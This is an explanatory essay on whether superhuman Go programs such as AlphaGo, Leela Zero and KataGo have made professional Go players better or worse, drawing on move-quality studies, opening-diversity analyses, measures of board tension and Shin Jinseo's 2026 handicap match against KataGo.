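# When superhuman AI makes human experts better, and when it makes them worse

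## What would count as AI making an expert better?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professional players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go took longer because a player has around 250 choices at each turn, over some 150 turns, which makes far too many sequences of moves for a program to check one by one. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that the milestone had come a decade early.

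AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before answering it, and lost the game. An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs that task better than the best humans. AlphaGo, which went on to beat other top players, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else.

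After a defeat of this kind, experts might give up, since no amount of work will make them the best, and their skill might then decline. Or they might study the AI's moves and improve.

Lee's own story gives some support to each. He retired in November 2019, and CNN (2019) quoted him as saying that even the number one player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated". *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo* (Yeon, 2026) also reports that AI's effect on what it meant to be a professional weighed heavily in his decision. Yet at a forum in Seoul in September 2026, according to *AI Grows More Sophisticated After AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026), Lee called the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, widely considered the best player alive, the difference between heaven and earth. He said that to have an even chance against Shin he would now need handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before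 play begins. He attributed the gap to AI. Players who used to rest or look over old games on the eve of a match now practise against programs until shortly before it starts.

This is expert testimony rather than a measurement. Lee had been retired for seven years, so the gap he described reflects any decline in his own play as well as any improvement in Shin's. *Lee Sedol Marks Ten Years Since the AlphaGo Match* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Lee also said that AI widened the differences in skill among players because those at the top make better use of it. If he is right, average skill could rise even if some players gained nothing.

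### Four meanings of "better"

The claim that AI made experts better can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without the AI. Go professionals show it in tournaments, where they have no program to consult. Assisted performance is how well the same person does the task while using the AI, and it is what an employer or client usually sees.

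A field can also gain knowledge without its experts becoming more skilled. If a program finds a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, everyone can build on it, though no mathematician has become any better at finding proofs. Go players might likewise learn good opening moves from a machine and play them by rote. Such gains may matter more to the rest of society than any one expert's skill, but they don't show whether that skill has improved.

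Another measure is the gap between people and the machine, which can widen even as people improve, because the machines improve too. In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself. A professional who had gained a lot from studying the 2016 program could have been further from the best program at the end of 2017 than at the start. The gap matters most where people have to check a machine's work, since a supervisor who has improved may still be unable to follow what the system is doing.

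An expert's performance with AI can improve while her performance without it declines. Suppose a specialist correctly diagnoses 70% of difficult cases on her own. Her hospital gives her an AI tool, and with it she gets 90% right. After a year the tool goes down for a week, and she gets 65% right. She now does 20 points better than she originally did when she has the tool, and 5 points worse when she doesn't. If the hospital records only her results with the tool, it will see the improvement and miss the drop. If it compares those results with the outage, it may overrate the tool, because 5 points of the 25-point gap are ability she used to have.

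Such a drop is usually called deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that maintained it. The three figures alone would not prove deskilling, because the cases in the outage week might have been harder or she might have been tired. Only a comparison with similar specialists who never had the tool could establish it. Even if she has lost some skill, the tool may still be worth using, depending on how often it fails and whether she needs her own judgement to notice when its answer is wrong.

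### Performance in practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer (using a skill in a new setting). Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. The two often diverge. In a classic 1930 experiment, rats learned a maze without showing it in their behaviour. They wandered the maze for ten days without reward and made many errors, but when food appeared at the end on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been rewarded from the start.

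The opposite case, in which people perform well but learn little, is more relevant to AI. In a 1979 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learned three sequences of arm movements, with 18 trials of each. Some practised one sequence at a time, and others practised all three in a random order. The first group moved faster during practice, but the random-order group did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later.

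Something similar happens with harder material. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) compared two ways of arranging homework in a university physics course over eight weeks. All students worked the same problems, either grouped by topic or with the topics mixed, and the two halves of the class swapped arrangements midway. Students scored lower on mixed homework than on grouped homework, 69% against 74% in the first half of the experiment and 67% against 76% in the second. But on surprise tests with new and harder problems, those who had done mixed homework averaged 54% against 43%, and later 47% against 27%. Even so, students rated the mixed homework as more difficult and thought they had learned less from it.

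Practice can teach more when it is harder. A student who has just solved two problems on electric fields knows how to approach a third before reading it. When the topics are mixed, she has to work out what kind of problem she faces and recall the right formula, as she will on a later test or in a job. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down or cause more errors in practice but help them retain more. Help can remove such difficulties. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) noted that telling learners about their errors more often improves their performance in training, yet can worsen it on a later test of retention or transfer. A program that comments on every move as soon as a player makes it gives this kind of frequent feedback.

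Effort does not always improve learning, however. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, a review, argues that the benefit may depend on how much the material demands of working memory, which in turn depends on the learner's expertise. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, complete beginners learning to read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, scored 34% on a delayed test after practising one type at a time and 24% after mixed practice. A beginner who cannot yet recognise any of the patterns may get little from having to tell them apart. Experts should be better able to benefit from difficulty, but this is an extrapolation, because most of these experiments taught people something new rather than testing how they keep up a skill over a career.

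### Fan's notation

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, carries the distinction over to AI with a few symbols. Z stands for the help assigned, that is, how the designers or experimenters have set up the AI: it may give answers, offer hints, or comment on the person's own attempt. A stands for the thinking that the person actually does. Y is the immediate output, such as the finished essay, program or diagnosis. K is unassisted ability, measured with the tool removed, and the change in it over a period of use is

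ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is ability at the start and K₁ ability at the end. For the invented specialist, K₀ is 70, the output with the tool is 90, K₁ is 65 and ΔK is −5. Fan sets a stricter standard for K than one week's results, because it should include retention over time and transfer to unfamiliar problems.

The most useful part of the scheme is that it separates Z from A. Suppose two chess players use the same program, set up to display the best move after every game. One reads the answer and goes on to the next game, while the other covers the screen, looks for an improvement herself, and then checks it. Z is the same for both players, but A is very different. A hint can also be wasted if the person just keeps asking for another. Fan treats A as a profile of several activities (planning, producing, monitoring, verifying and correcting), since a person may hand over one and keep the rest.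 Experimenters can randomly assign Z much more easily than A, and none of the trials Fan reviewed randomised A. So when people who did more of the thinking also learned more, the reason may be that they were more motivated.

### Measuring skill in games

Engines and ratings allow better measurement of unassisted ability in board games than is possible in most professions. An engine is a program that plays a board game and evaluates its positions, such as Stockfish in chess or KataGo in Go. AlphaGo evaluated positions with a value function. DeepMind had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained a neural network to predict each game's winner from a single position. To choose a move, AlphaGo looked ahead along promising lines of play and scored the positions it reached.

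Analysts can use the same engine to grade a person's move. They compare its estimate of the player's winning chances after its own preferred move with its estimate after the move the player chose. If those chances are 56% and 52%, the player's choice lowered them by 4 percentage points. A smaller loss means a better move. The average loss over many moves measures how well one player plays or, as in studies of professional Go since AlphaGo, how well a whole profession plays.

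As Dean explains, AlphaGo's value function estimated how often the program would win from a position when it played both sides. A move that lowers this estimate by 4 percentage points may make almost no difference in a game between two people. The measure also doesn't reward a player for choosing a slightly worse move that is very hard for a human opponent to answer, and it counts memorised engine moves in full.

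An Elo rating measures something else, success against other players. It is a number computed from a player's results against rated opponents, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a game between them should go. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player rated 100 points higher expects about 0.64. After the game the rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score, so beating a much weaker opponent earns very little.

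Elo ratings are relative, so they poorly measure whether a whole profession has improved. If every player became stronger by the same amount, their expected results against each other would stay the same, and so would their ratings. Analysts can detect such a general rise by measuring move quality, provided that they grade old and new games with the same version of the same engine.

### Three questions for each case

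Studies of AI and skill are designed so differently that their headline results are hard to compare. Three questions help sort the studies.

- Was the AI superhuman at this task? A system that outplays every human may hold knowledge that no teacher has. A weaker system can still save an expert time or catch her slips, but there is less reason to expect it to take her beyond what her field already knows.
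- Were the people already experts? A student who leans on AI may fail to acquire a skill, whereas an expert may lose one. Fan adds that expertise belongs to a person in a particular domain at a particular time: an experienced programmer who takes up an unfamiliar software library is, for that purpose, a learner.
- Did the researchers measure the outcome without the AI? If they did not, they measured assisted performance, and the person's own ability may have gone either way.

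Few studies meet all three criteria. Fan's map of the evidence, which is meant to be illustrative rather than complete, includes eleven individual studies that at least partly measured unassisted learning. In eight of them, the participants were still learning the skill in question. Only one tested working professionals as such, 64 software engineers, and they were learning a library new to them. The map does not record whether the AI was superhuman at the task, and for much of the work people bring to a general-purpose assistant, such as writing an essay, it is unclear what being better than the best human would mean. Professional Go avoids these difficulties. The programs are clearly stronger than any living player, the players were experts before the programs arrived, and the players compete in tournaments without AI help.

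## Did professional Go players improve after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players choose better opening moves than they did before 2016, according to estimates from today's Go engines. Researchers and players disagree about whether professionals also play better after the opening, when most games are decided. The evidence comes from records of tournament games, so it shows how professionals play without AI help.

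### Scoring 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They took only the first 60 moves of each game, because an earlier study by two of them had suggested that players learned from AI mostly in that part. For each move, the engine KataGo simulated 10,000 ways the game might go, 58 billion in all. The score is 100 minus the winning chances, in percentage points, that the move cost the player:

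decision quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_player),

where W_engine is the player's chance of winning, in per cent, after the engine's move, and W_player her chance after her own.

Suppose Black is about to play the ninth move of a game. KataGo would play in the upper left corner, and estimates that Black would then have a 48% chance of winning. Black plays on the right side instead, which lowers her estimated chance to 45.5%. Her move scores 97.5 because it is 2.5 percentage points worse than KataGo's. KataGo's move would have scored 100, whether she worked it out during the game or had memorized it the night before.

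The researchers also measured how early each game departed from earlier games. They found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in their database contained, and subtracted its number from 60, so earlier novelty scores higher. If other games had begun with the same eight moves but none had continued with Black's ninth, the ninth move is the novel one and the game scores 51. Novelty scores drifted down over the decades until 2016, as expected when a growing record leaves fewer sequences untried, and then rose sharply.

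Decision quality, by contrast, barely changed between 1950 and 2016, which the researchers had not expected, and then rose. Their yearly estimates control for who was playing, so they would not show progress that came from each generation starting out a little stronger than the last and then staying at its level. Professionals of 2015 may therefore have been stronger than those of 1950, even though the estimates stayed flat. The same control makes the later rise more telling, because it means that players were playing better than they themselves had a few years earlier.

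Decision quality rose by an average of about 0.6 points per move. The figures below, from Shin and colleagues' regression, show average decision quality relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI arrived.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The novel move of each game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, novel moves (those that left the known sequences) were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves had become better than known ones, but in the regression they still scored slightly lower, although they had improved more.

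The paper's title suggests that greater novelty improved players' decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they improved. Each game has one novel move among as many as 60. Even a large improvement in that one move adds little to the average, and the other moves improved by 0.6 points too. An early novel move might still help if it led to positions that players handled better, but the regression doesn't test this. The paper leaves open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

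### Openings before and after 2017

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a shorter period. They used the Go program Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 through 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. Their turning point is February 2017, when an update to Leela Zero's predecessor, Leela, adopted a learning method similar to AlphaGo's. The updated Leela was the first publicly available program to surpass the best human players.

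Before the update, a professional's average opening move left her chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's choice would have. Afterwards, this gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%. The study's estimates imply that the gain over the earlier trend grew from about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the update to 1.3 points by the end of 2019.

Players also made fewer bad mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it left the player's chance of winning at least 10 percentage points lower than after her previous move. Before the update, a professional made only about one such error every six games, and that rate then fell by about a third. The largest drop in a game shrank by 22%, and players chose the engine's top move more often.

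Players of all ages improved, but those under 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older players. Players from China and South Korea improved more than those from Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted far less attention. On Google's 100-point index, search interest in AlphaGo was 4 in Japan, 92 in South Korea and 100 in China.

Weaker professionals improved slightly more than stronger ones. The loss per move shrank by up to 49% in the bottom fifth of players and by up to 45% in the top tenth. This seems to conflict with Lee Sedol's view that AI has widened the differences among players. But the figures end in 2019 and cover only openings, where a weaker professional can copy an engine about as easily as a champion can. Lee may be right about the rest of the game, or about later years.

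To test whether the engines caused the improvement, Choi and colleagues couldn't simply compare professionals who used them with professionals who didn't. Nobody has records of who used what, and by 2018 hardly any professional was untouched by AI. They instead compared groups that probably used the engines to different degrees, such as younger and older players. Their difference-in-differences analysis measured how much each group changed and subtracted one change from the other, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new tournament format. Younger and older players' play had changed in parallel before February 2017 and diverged afterwards. Since older players used engines too, the difference between the groups should understate the full effect.

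The method assumes that the trends for younger and older players would have stayed parallel without AI. They might not have, because younger players might have picked up any new style faster, and many were approaching their best years while some older players were past theirs. The trends were parallel for two years before the update, which is some reassurance, but that is a short period. The moves players chose are stronger evidence of AI's influence. Relative to older players, younger players increased their rate of matching the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points, but their rate of choosing any of its top five moves by only 1.8 points. Studying the engine's recommendations would favour its first choice this strongly, but general improvement would not obviously do so.

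Choi and colleagues also checked an older program, Crazy Stone, and found no improvement after its 2015 release. They conclude that players learned from the engines' superior moves, not merely from extra practice. But the check doesn't rule out practice as the explanation, because Crazy Stone would also have been a poor practice partner for a professional. Its Elo rating was just below 2,000, against about 3,800 for the best humans.

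In the same study, players won about 2.6 percentage points more often when their average opening move was one point better. The engine's estimates imply a larger gain, about 15 points for 15 moves that are each one point better, but humans often throw away an advantage that a program would keep. At the observed rate, the average gain of 0.756 points would bring about two extra wins in 100 games against an opponent who had not improved. That estimate may be too low, because a difficult opening makes both players lose more per move, which obscures the link between one player's mistakes and the result.

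### AlphaGo's games and the open engines

AlphaGo's match against Lee gave professionals five games to study and a strong reason to study them. They could see where AlphaGo had played, but without the program they had to guess how it would have responded if Lee had played differently.

Players could use Leela and its successors to answer such questions at home. For any position, Leela Zero displayed several candidate moves, with the chance of winning after each and the continuation it predicted. A player could also try her own move and immediately see the program's reply. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 interview in which Shin Jinseo said he had used such a program since 2017, and a 2021 interview in which he said the old practice of replaying a game with fellow players to find the mistakes had become almost meaningless.

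Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this gap to separate the two influences. They graded 1.3 million moves played by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, and divided the period at AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. Move quality hardly changed in the 19 months between the two events, but rose clearly after Leela Zero's release.

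They also found a group of players who had little access to the engines. South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in service could play at most one tournament game a month and had no powerful computer to study with. After the release in October 2017, players outside the military improved, while those in service stayed at roughly the same level. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a longer version of the study from 2020, found that after the release, players with access closed the gap to the engine by 0.278 percentage points more than players in the military. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release, the difference was 0.076 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

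Besides losing access to Go software, soldiers play less and see less of the colleagues who are discussing the latest moves. But this was equally true before 2017, so it can't easily explain why the two groups diverged only then. The comparison probably shows the overall effect of taking part in a Go community where engines are widely used, and a player's own access to an engine is a large part of that effect.

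The timing is evidence against the idea that the shock of Lee's defeat was enough to make professionals better. If renewed motivation or a new openness to strange moves had been sufficient, the improvement should have begun in 2016 rather than 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) also reports that agreement between human moves and those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became public. Slow learning from AlphaGo's own games could also explain the timing, since professionals may have needed a year or more to digest them and gained access to more data on AlphaGo's play in 2017.

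It is less clear why the open engines were so useful. Shin, Kim and Kim credit access to the AI's reasoning, though "reasoning" overstates what the engines provide, which is a list of moves with percentages. Choi and colleagues note that the programs don't explain why one choice is better than another. Karlsson, an essayist, suggests that players improved simply through exposure, as they could now watch a superhuman program play in as many positions as they liked. Open engines gave players both the analysis and the exposure at once, so the timing of the improvement can't separate their effects.

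### Other changes and the choice of engine

Professional Go was already changing before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that whole-board tension had been rising since 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. Whole-board tension measures how strongly different parts of a position depend on each other. The early rise began with the help of much weaker programs, or without any program, and may have contributed to the later one. In the opening, however, Choi and colleagues found only a very small upward trend in move quality before February 2017. The extra quarterly gain after that was about 17 times as large.

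The pandemic is a concern for the longer study, whose data run to 2021, because tournaments moved online, where getting secret help from a program is much easier than in a tournament hall. The 2020 version of the Korean study examined one such case. But Choi and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2019, and most of the improvement they measured was complete or well under way by then.

A more basic concern is that both studies used an engine to judge how well people played. Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, a program those players had been studying. The 2023 study used KataGo, a different program that also learned largely by playing against itself. If both programs tend to favor the same move among equally good ones, a player who adopts that tendency will seem to improve without playing any better.

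This explanation can't be complete, because the engines beat every human, so their preferred moves are better on average. Game results also provide some evidence of improvement. After the release, younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players', with other factors held constant. But in Choi and colleagues' analysis, better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that rise, and some of the rest may have come from younger players approaching their best years.

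### The objection that players memorised openings

A player can copy a strong move without understanding it, so Shin and colleagues tested whether copying explained the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but when these were excluded, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Moves played immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's line also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, even though the sequence was new by move 21 in 99% of games. The researchers also added 600,000 engine moves to the historical record, as if they had been played before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been reproducing the programs' sequences, fewer of their moves should then have counted as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

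*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a September 2025 post by a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, argues that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. In chess, the pieces interact across a small board, so one unexpected move can make everything a player has prepared useless. In Go, the early fighting takes place in corners that are far apart. Players learn joseki, standard sequences for a single corner or side, and can combine them in an enormous number of ways. A whole-board position may therefore never have been played before, even though every part of it is familiar to both players.

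In a practice game described in the post, the position at move 7 did not appear in a database of 80,000 games, but up to move 36 both players made only moves they had memorised for the local position. The critic adds that an opening position often has more than ten almost equally good moves and that strong players know most of them, so a player who avoids the engine's first choice may still be playing a memorised move. If the critic is right, all the tests based on new sequences or departures from the engine give the wrong point at which players stop relying on memory.

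The critic adds that the improvement ends at move 60, that games usually last about 240 moves, and that the first 60 rarely decide anything. In a typical tournament game, the critic makes at most five to ten real decisions before that point. If players had understood the ideas behind their new openings, they should also have improved in the middle game. They did not, which suggests that AI has had a minimal effect on human skill.

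This is largely persuasive as a criticism of the tests. A professional who has learned a corner sequence from KataGo can use it in thousands of positions that no one has seen before, and the tests would count this as independent thinking. Removing exact matches does not solve the problem, because she may have memorised the engine's second choice. Shin and colleagues claimed only that memorisation was not the sole explanation, but their tests don't firmly establish even that for the opening.

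The claim about move 60 is weaker. Shin, Kim and Kim number each player's own moves, so the improvement they found in moves 1 to 50 covers roughly the first 100 moves of a game. They also found that humans fell furthest short of the engine in their own moves 31 to 60, or about moves 61 to 120 of the game, which is where the critic says the important decisions begin. But it is unclear exactly where the improvement ends, because the 2023 study, which counts both players' moves together, found gains for moves 21 to 50 and none for 51 to 60. That is hard to reconcile with a gain lasting to move 100. Beyond about move 100, there is no improvement in the Korean data.

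The figures in Choi and colleagues also allow a rough check for improvement after the opening. Younger players gained more than older players, by an average of 0.203 points per move over moves 1 to 30 and 0.050 points over moves 1 to 180. If they had gained nothing extra after move 30, the longer average would have been about 0.034. Their extra gain over the remaining 150 moves was therefore about 0.02 points per move, which is a tenth of the extra gain in the opening and may be within the margin of error. This comparison would miss any improvement that both groups shared, but a large gain in the middle game would probably have produced a larger difference between them.

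Winning chances are a poor scale for this question, as the critic also points out. White receives compensation points, called komi, for moving second. On the critic's computer, White's chances on an empty board are 60% with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with 6.5, so early in the game a single point is worth 16 percentage points. Once a player's chances are down to 10%, even a terrible move can lower them by no more than 10 percentage points. The scale therefore magnifies early mistakes and shrinks many late ones. The critic uses this to explain why the opening looks so bad, but it also makes late improvement harder to see. Two other effects could hide improvement too, though nobody has shown that either occurred. Better openings on both sides might produce closer middle games, in which the same small mistake lowers a player's chances more than it used to. The greater tension that Cerioli and colleagues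 measured could also make positions harder, and a player who makes as many mistakes as before in harder positions has become stronger.

In the discussion of Vazquez Nuñez's essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026), one commenter set a demanding test, that players must understand the moves they copy well enough to keep playing at a higher level after the opening. Another replied, in effect, that Go players have always copied new openings that masters were winning with, mostly without understanding them.

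Whether professionals have improved since AlphaGo depends on what improvement means. They knew joseki (standard corner sequences) by heart long before AlphaGo, and many have since replaced worse ones with better ones. They now play the opening better without assistance, which is a real gain even if it came entirely from memory. The case that their judgement has improved depends on the middle game, and it is much weaker. A better test would compare how many points of territory players lost per move in positions of similar difficulty before and after 2017.

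## How has human Go changed, and how close is it to the machines?

Professional Go players still open their games in much the same broad ways as they did in the mid-twentieth century. AlphaGo set off a few years of rapid change in the opening, but mostly within familiar patterns. The fighting after the opening has changed more, and the best programs remain well ahead of the best humans in this phase.

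### Four centuries of opening moves

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games that people played between 1600 and 2024. He concentrated on the first two moves, Black's first stone and White's reply. Games that share these moves tend to resemble each other up to move 50. There are 16,902 possible pairs of first moves after accounting for the board's symmetry, but players in the database used only 256 of them, and the eight most common pairs covered 90% of the games.

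Because a few openings dominate, simply counting the openings in use would be misleading. One that somebody tried once would count as much as one that appeared in thousands of games. Beheim therefore calculated the effective number of openings,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If players use ten openings equally often, D is 10. If they use two, but choose one of them in 90% of games, D is only 1.4. For the whole database it is 11.1. Some years have far more surviving games than others, so Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the results.

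Players could replace every opening with a different one and leave D unchanged. To measure that kind of turnover, Beheim compared the mix of openings in each period with the mix in the period before, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Here P and Q are the two mixes, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one mix departs from another. The result is zero if the two periods have identical mixes, and it grows as the mixes differ more.

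By these measures, AlphaGo's influence was modest. New openings flourished most in the decades before the Second World War, especially the early 1930s, when young professionals in Japan abandoned the old patterns for radical experiments, nearly all of which had died out by the 1990s. Diversity recovered in the 1970s and 1980s, then fell to its lowest point in 2012. It rose moderately after AlphaGo, and in 2018, soon after strong programs became public, the divergence from the previous year jumped. In the most recent years, that divergence was back to its pre-AlphaGo level. The divergence in moves three to five also jumped and then fell back.

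This is compatible with the finding by Shin, Kim and colleagues that novelty rose sharply after 2016. They looked for new sequences anywhere in the first 60 moves, whereas a new reply at move 12 would not affect Beheim's figures. Players seem to have found many new continuations within the old families of openings. A few rare openings came back, but no major new family emerged.

One reason may be that the old families were already good. AlphaGo Zero and its successors learned without any human games, so they could have settled on first moves no professional would have considered. Beheim argues that they largely rediscovered human openings instead, and takes this as a sign that centuries of trial and error had worked. This is only limited evidence of human skill, because professionals have studied the first two moves longer than any other part of the game, and many choices there may be about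 equally good.

### Do players now play more alike?

Players who learn from the same few programs may also start to play alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity.

Beheim's evidence for such a convergence is mixed. After 2016, the first two moves became slightly more varied, but the continuations became less varied in one major family of openings, where the players take 4-4 points in neighbouring corners. Continuations in that family had become far more varied between 1992 and 2015. In another common family, where the players take 4-4 points in opposite corners, the number of continuations has stayed roughly the same.

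The way engines rank moves could encourage this narrowing. When five moves are almost equally good, an engine still ranks one of them first. In Choi and Kang's study of openings, younger professionals favoured the engine's first choice in particular. If every professional does the same, the other four moves can disappear from tournament play with almost no gain in quality.

AI cannot explain the whole decline in diversity, since diversity reached its lowest point four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Beheim points to changes in the community of players. Postwar diversity was greatest around the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now and they formed many small groups. Today they form a few very large ones. In a large, well-connected group, good ideas spread quickly, but so do judgments that an idea is bad, and players may give up on an opening before anyone has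 explored it properly. The internet had therefore probably begun to make players more alike before engines could advise them. Beheim's yearly figures can't show how much engines added to this effect.

### How the middle game became more tangled

Cerioli and colleagues' study of whole-board tension follows professional games well beyond the opening. When tension is low, a player can settle a fight in one corner and then turn to the next, but when it is high, a single stone may change the prospects of several groups at once.

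To measure this, Cerioli and colleagues had KataGo predict who would eventually control each point on the board. They then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the predictions changed for each group of stones and each contested area. After repeating this many times, they treated two groups as strongly linked if their predictions tended to change together, whether the changes favoured the same player or opposite players. They gave nearby groups more weight than distant ones.

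Tension is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, of the table of all these links. It rises with both the strength of the links and the number of groups involved in the same fight. A position with only two groups, joined by a link of strength w, has a λ₁ of w, while a position with four groups, all linked to one another at strength w, has a λ₁ of 3w.

Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. The total was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008 to a peak in 2016–2019, and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, the tension in professionals' games has been close to that in Leela Zero's, though slightly lower around the middle-game peak.

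These figures show how complicated players' positions were, which move-quality scores leave out. They make it more plausible that professionals have improved after the opening, even if they make as many mistakes there as before.

More tension does not in itself mean better play, though. Beginners' games are the most tense, even more than games of random moves, because beginners crowd their stones together and leave fights unresolved. Among amateurs, tension falls as rank rises. Cerioli and colleagues argue that if professionals had simply improved in the old way after 2008, their games would have become calmer. They believe professionals instead learned a new style from AI. But a pattern across amateur ranks need not hold for changes among professionals over time.

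Professionals also haven't mastered the positions they now create. In games that are still evenly balanced, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. This fits the earlier evidence that professionals' gains were largest in the opening. Some players may even have learned from engines how to reach complicated positions without learning how to handle them.

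The timing leaves the cause uncertain. The early rise coincided with programs such as Crazy Stone, which professionals had little reason to copy. Komi had also grown, and a larger komi gives Black less room to play safe. The sample combines Japanese titles with international cups, some of which did not exist in 1980, so it does not follow one stable set of players. The peak after 2016 is easier to connect with AI, but the study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, like the players in military service whom the Korean researchers used.

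### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

People always lose ordinary games against the best programs, so the results show little about how large the gap is. Beheim notes that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which it could calculate only by having programs play each other. If those ratings are taken literally, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The size of the handicap a person needs for an even contest is a better measure of the gap.

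Shin Jinseo played KataGo in Seoul in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. *With Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (Guancha, 2026) put his lead at the start of the final game at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. *Korean Player Shin Jinseo Defeats KataGo* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) valued the two stones at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

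He lost the first game, on 17 July, despite these advantages. *Ten Years After Lee Sedol* (Segye Ilbo, 2026) reports that he resigned after 245 moves. The same newspaper later called the game a crushing defeat in which an early move had caught him off guard. Shin had hoped to win all three games, but now thought even one win would be difficult.

For the second game, on 19 July, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to recover the points it had given away. He steered the opening into the "flying dagger", a standard corner sequence that can run for dozens of moves and, as Yangcheng Evening News explains, fills a big part of the board early. KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle game, and at one stage Shin thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

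The deciding game, on 21 July, was calmer. KataGo opened differently, and Shin again avoided complicated fights and built secure territory. At move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a large area from the top of the board towards the centre. He won by 11.5 points.

In *Shin Jinseo: Not Beating AI but Narrowing the Gap* (Kim, 2026), Shin said that games without a handicap were still too hard and that a human playing at full strength could barely hold out. The scores support this. If he began each game about 18 points ahead, KataGo gained roughly 13 or 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. Either gain would normally be enough to beat him in an even game. These estimates are rough because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to avoid a risky fight, and Shin did so deliberately.

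Before the match, most observers thought two stones would not be enough. According to Guancha, the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that a single win for Shin would have counted as a success. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals two stones. Those results suggest that a typical professional would need at least three stones for an even contest. Shin's victory suggests that the best human player, with plenty of time and a good plan, may need only two.

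But three games are very few. If the games were independent and had the same odds, two wins out of three would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true chance of winning anywhere between 9% and 99%, so Shin could have been a clear underdog or a strong favourite. The games were not really independent, since he changed his approach after the first.

The terms of the match make the result still harder to interpret. KataGo might have played better with several minutes per move, and Shin might have played worse with less time. KataGo is also freely available, so a challenger can practice against it for weeks, while the program is not specially prepared to play him. The match partly tested Shin's ability to protect a large lead against one particular opponent, which takes great skill but is different from playing an even game well.

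The match also can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2016. Lee and the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, both played even games, and against different programs. Testing whether humans were catching up would require a series of handicap matches over several years against the same version of KataGo, with the same time limits.

### What players say they gained and lost

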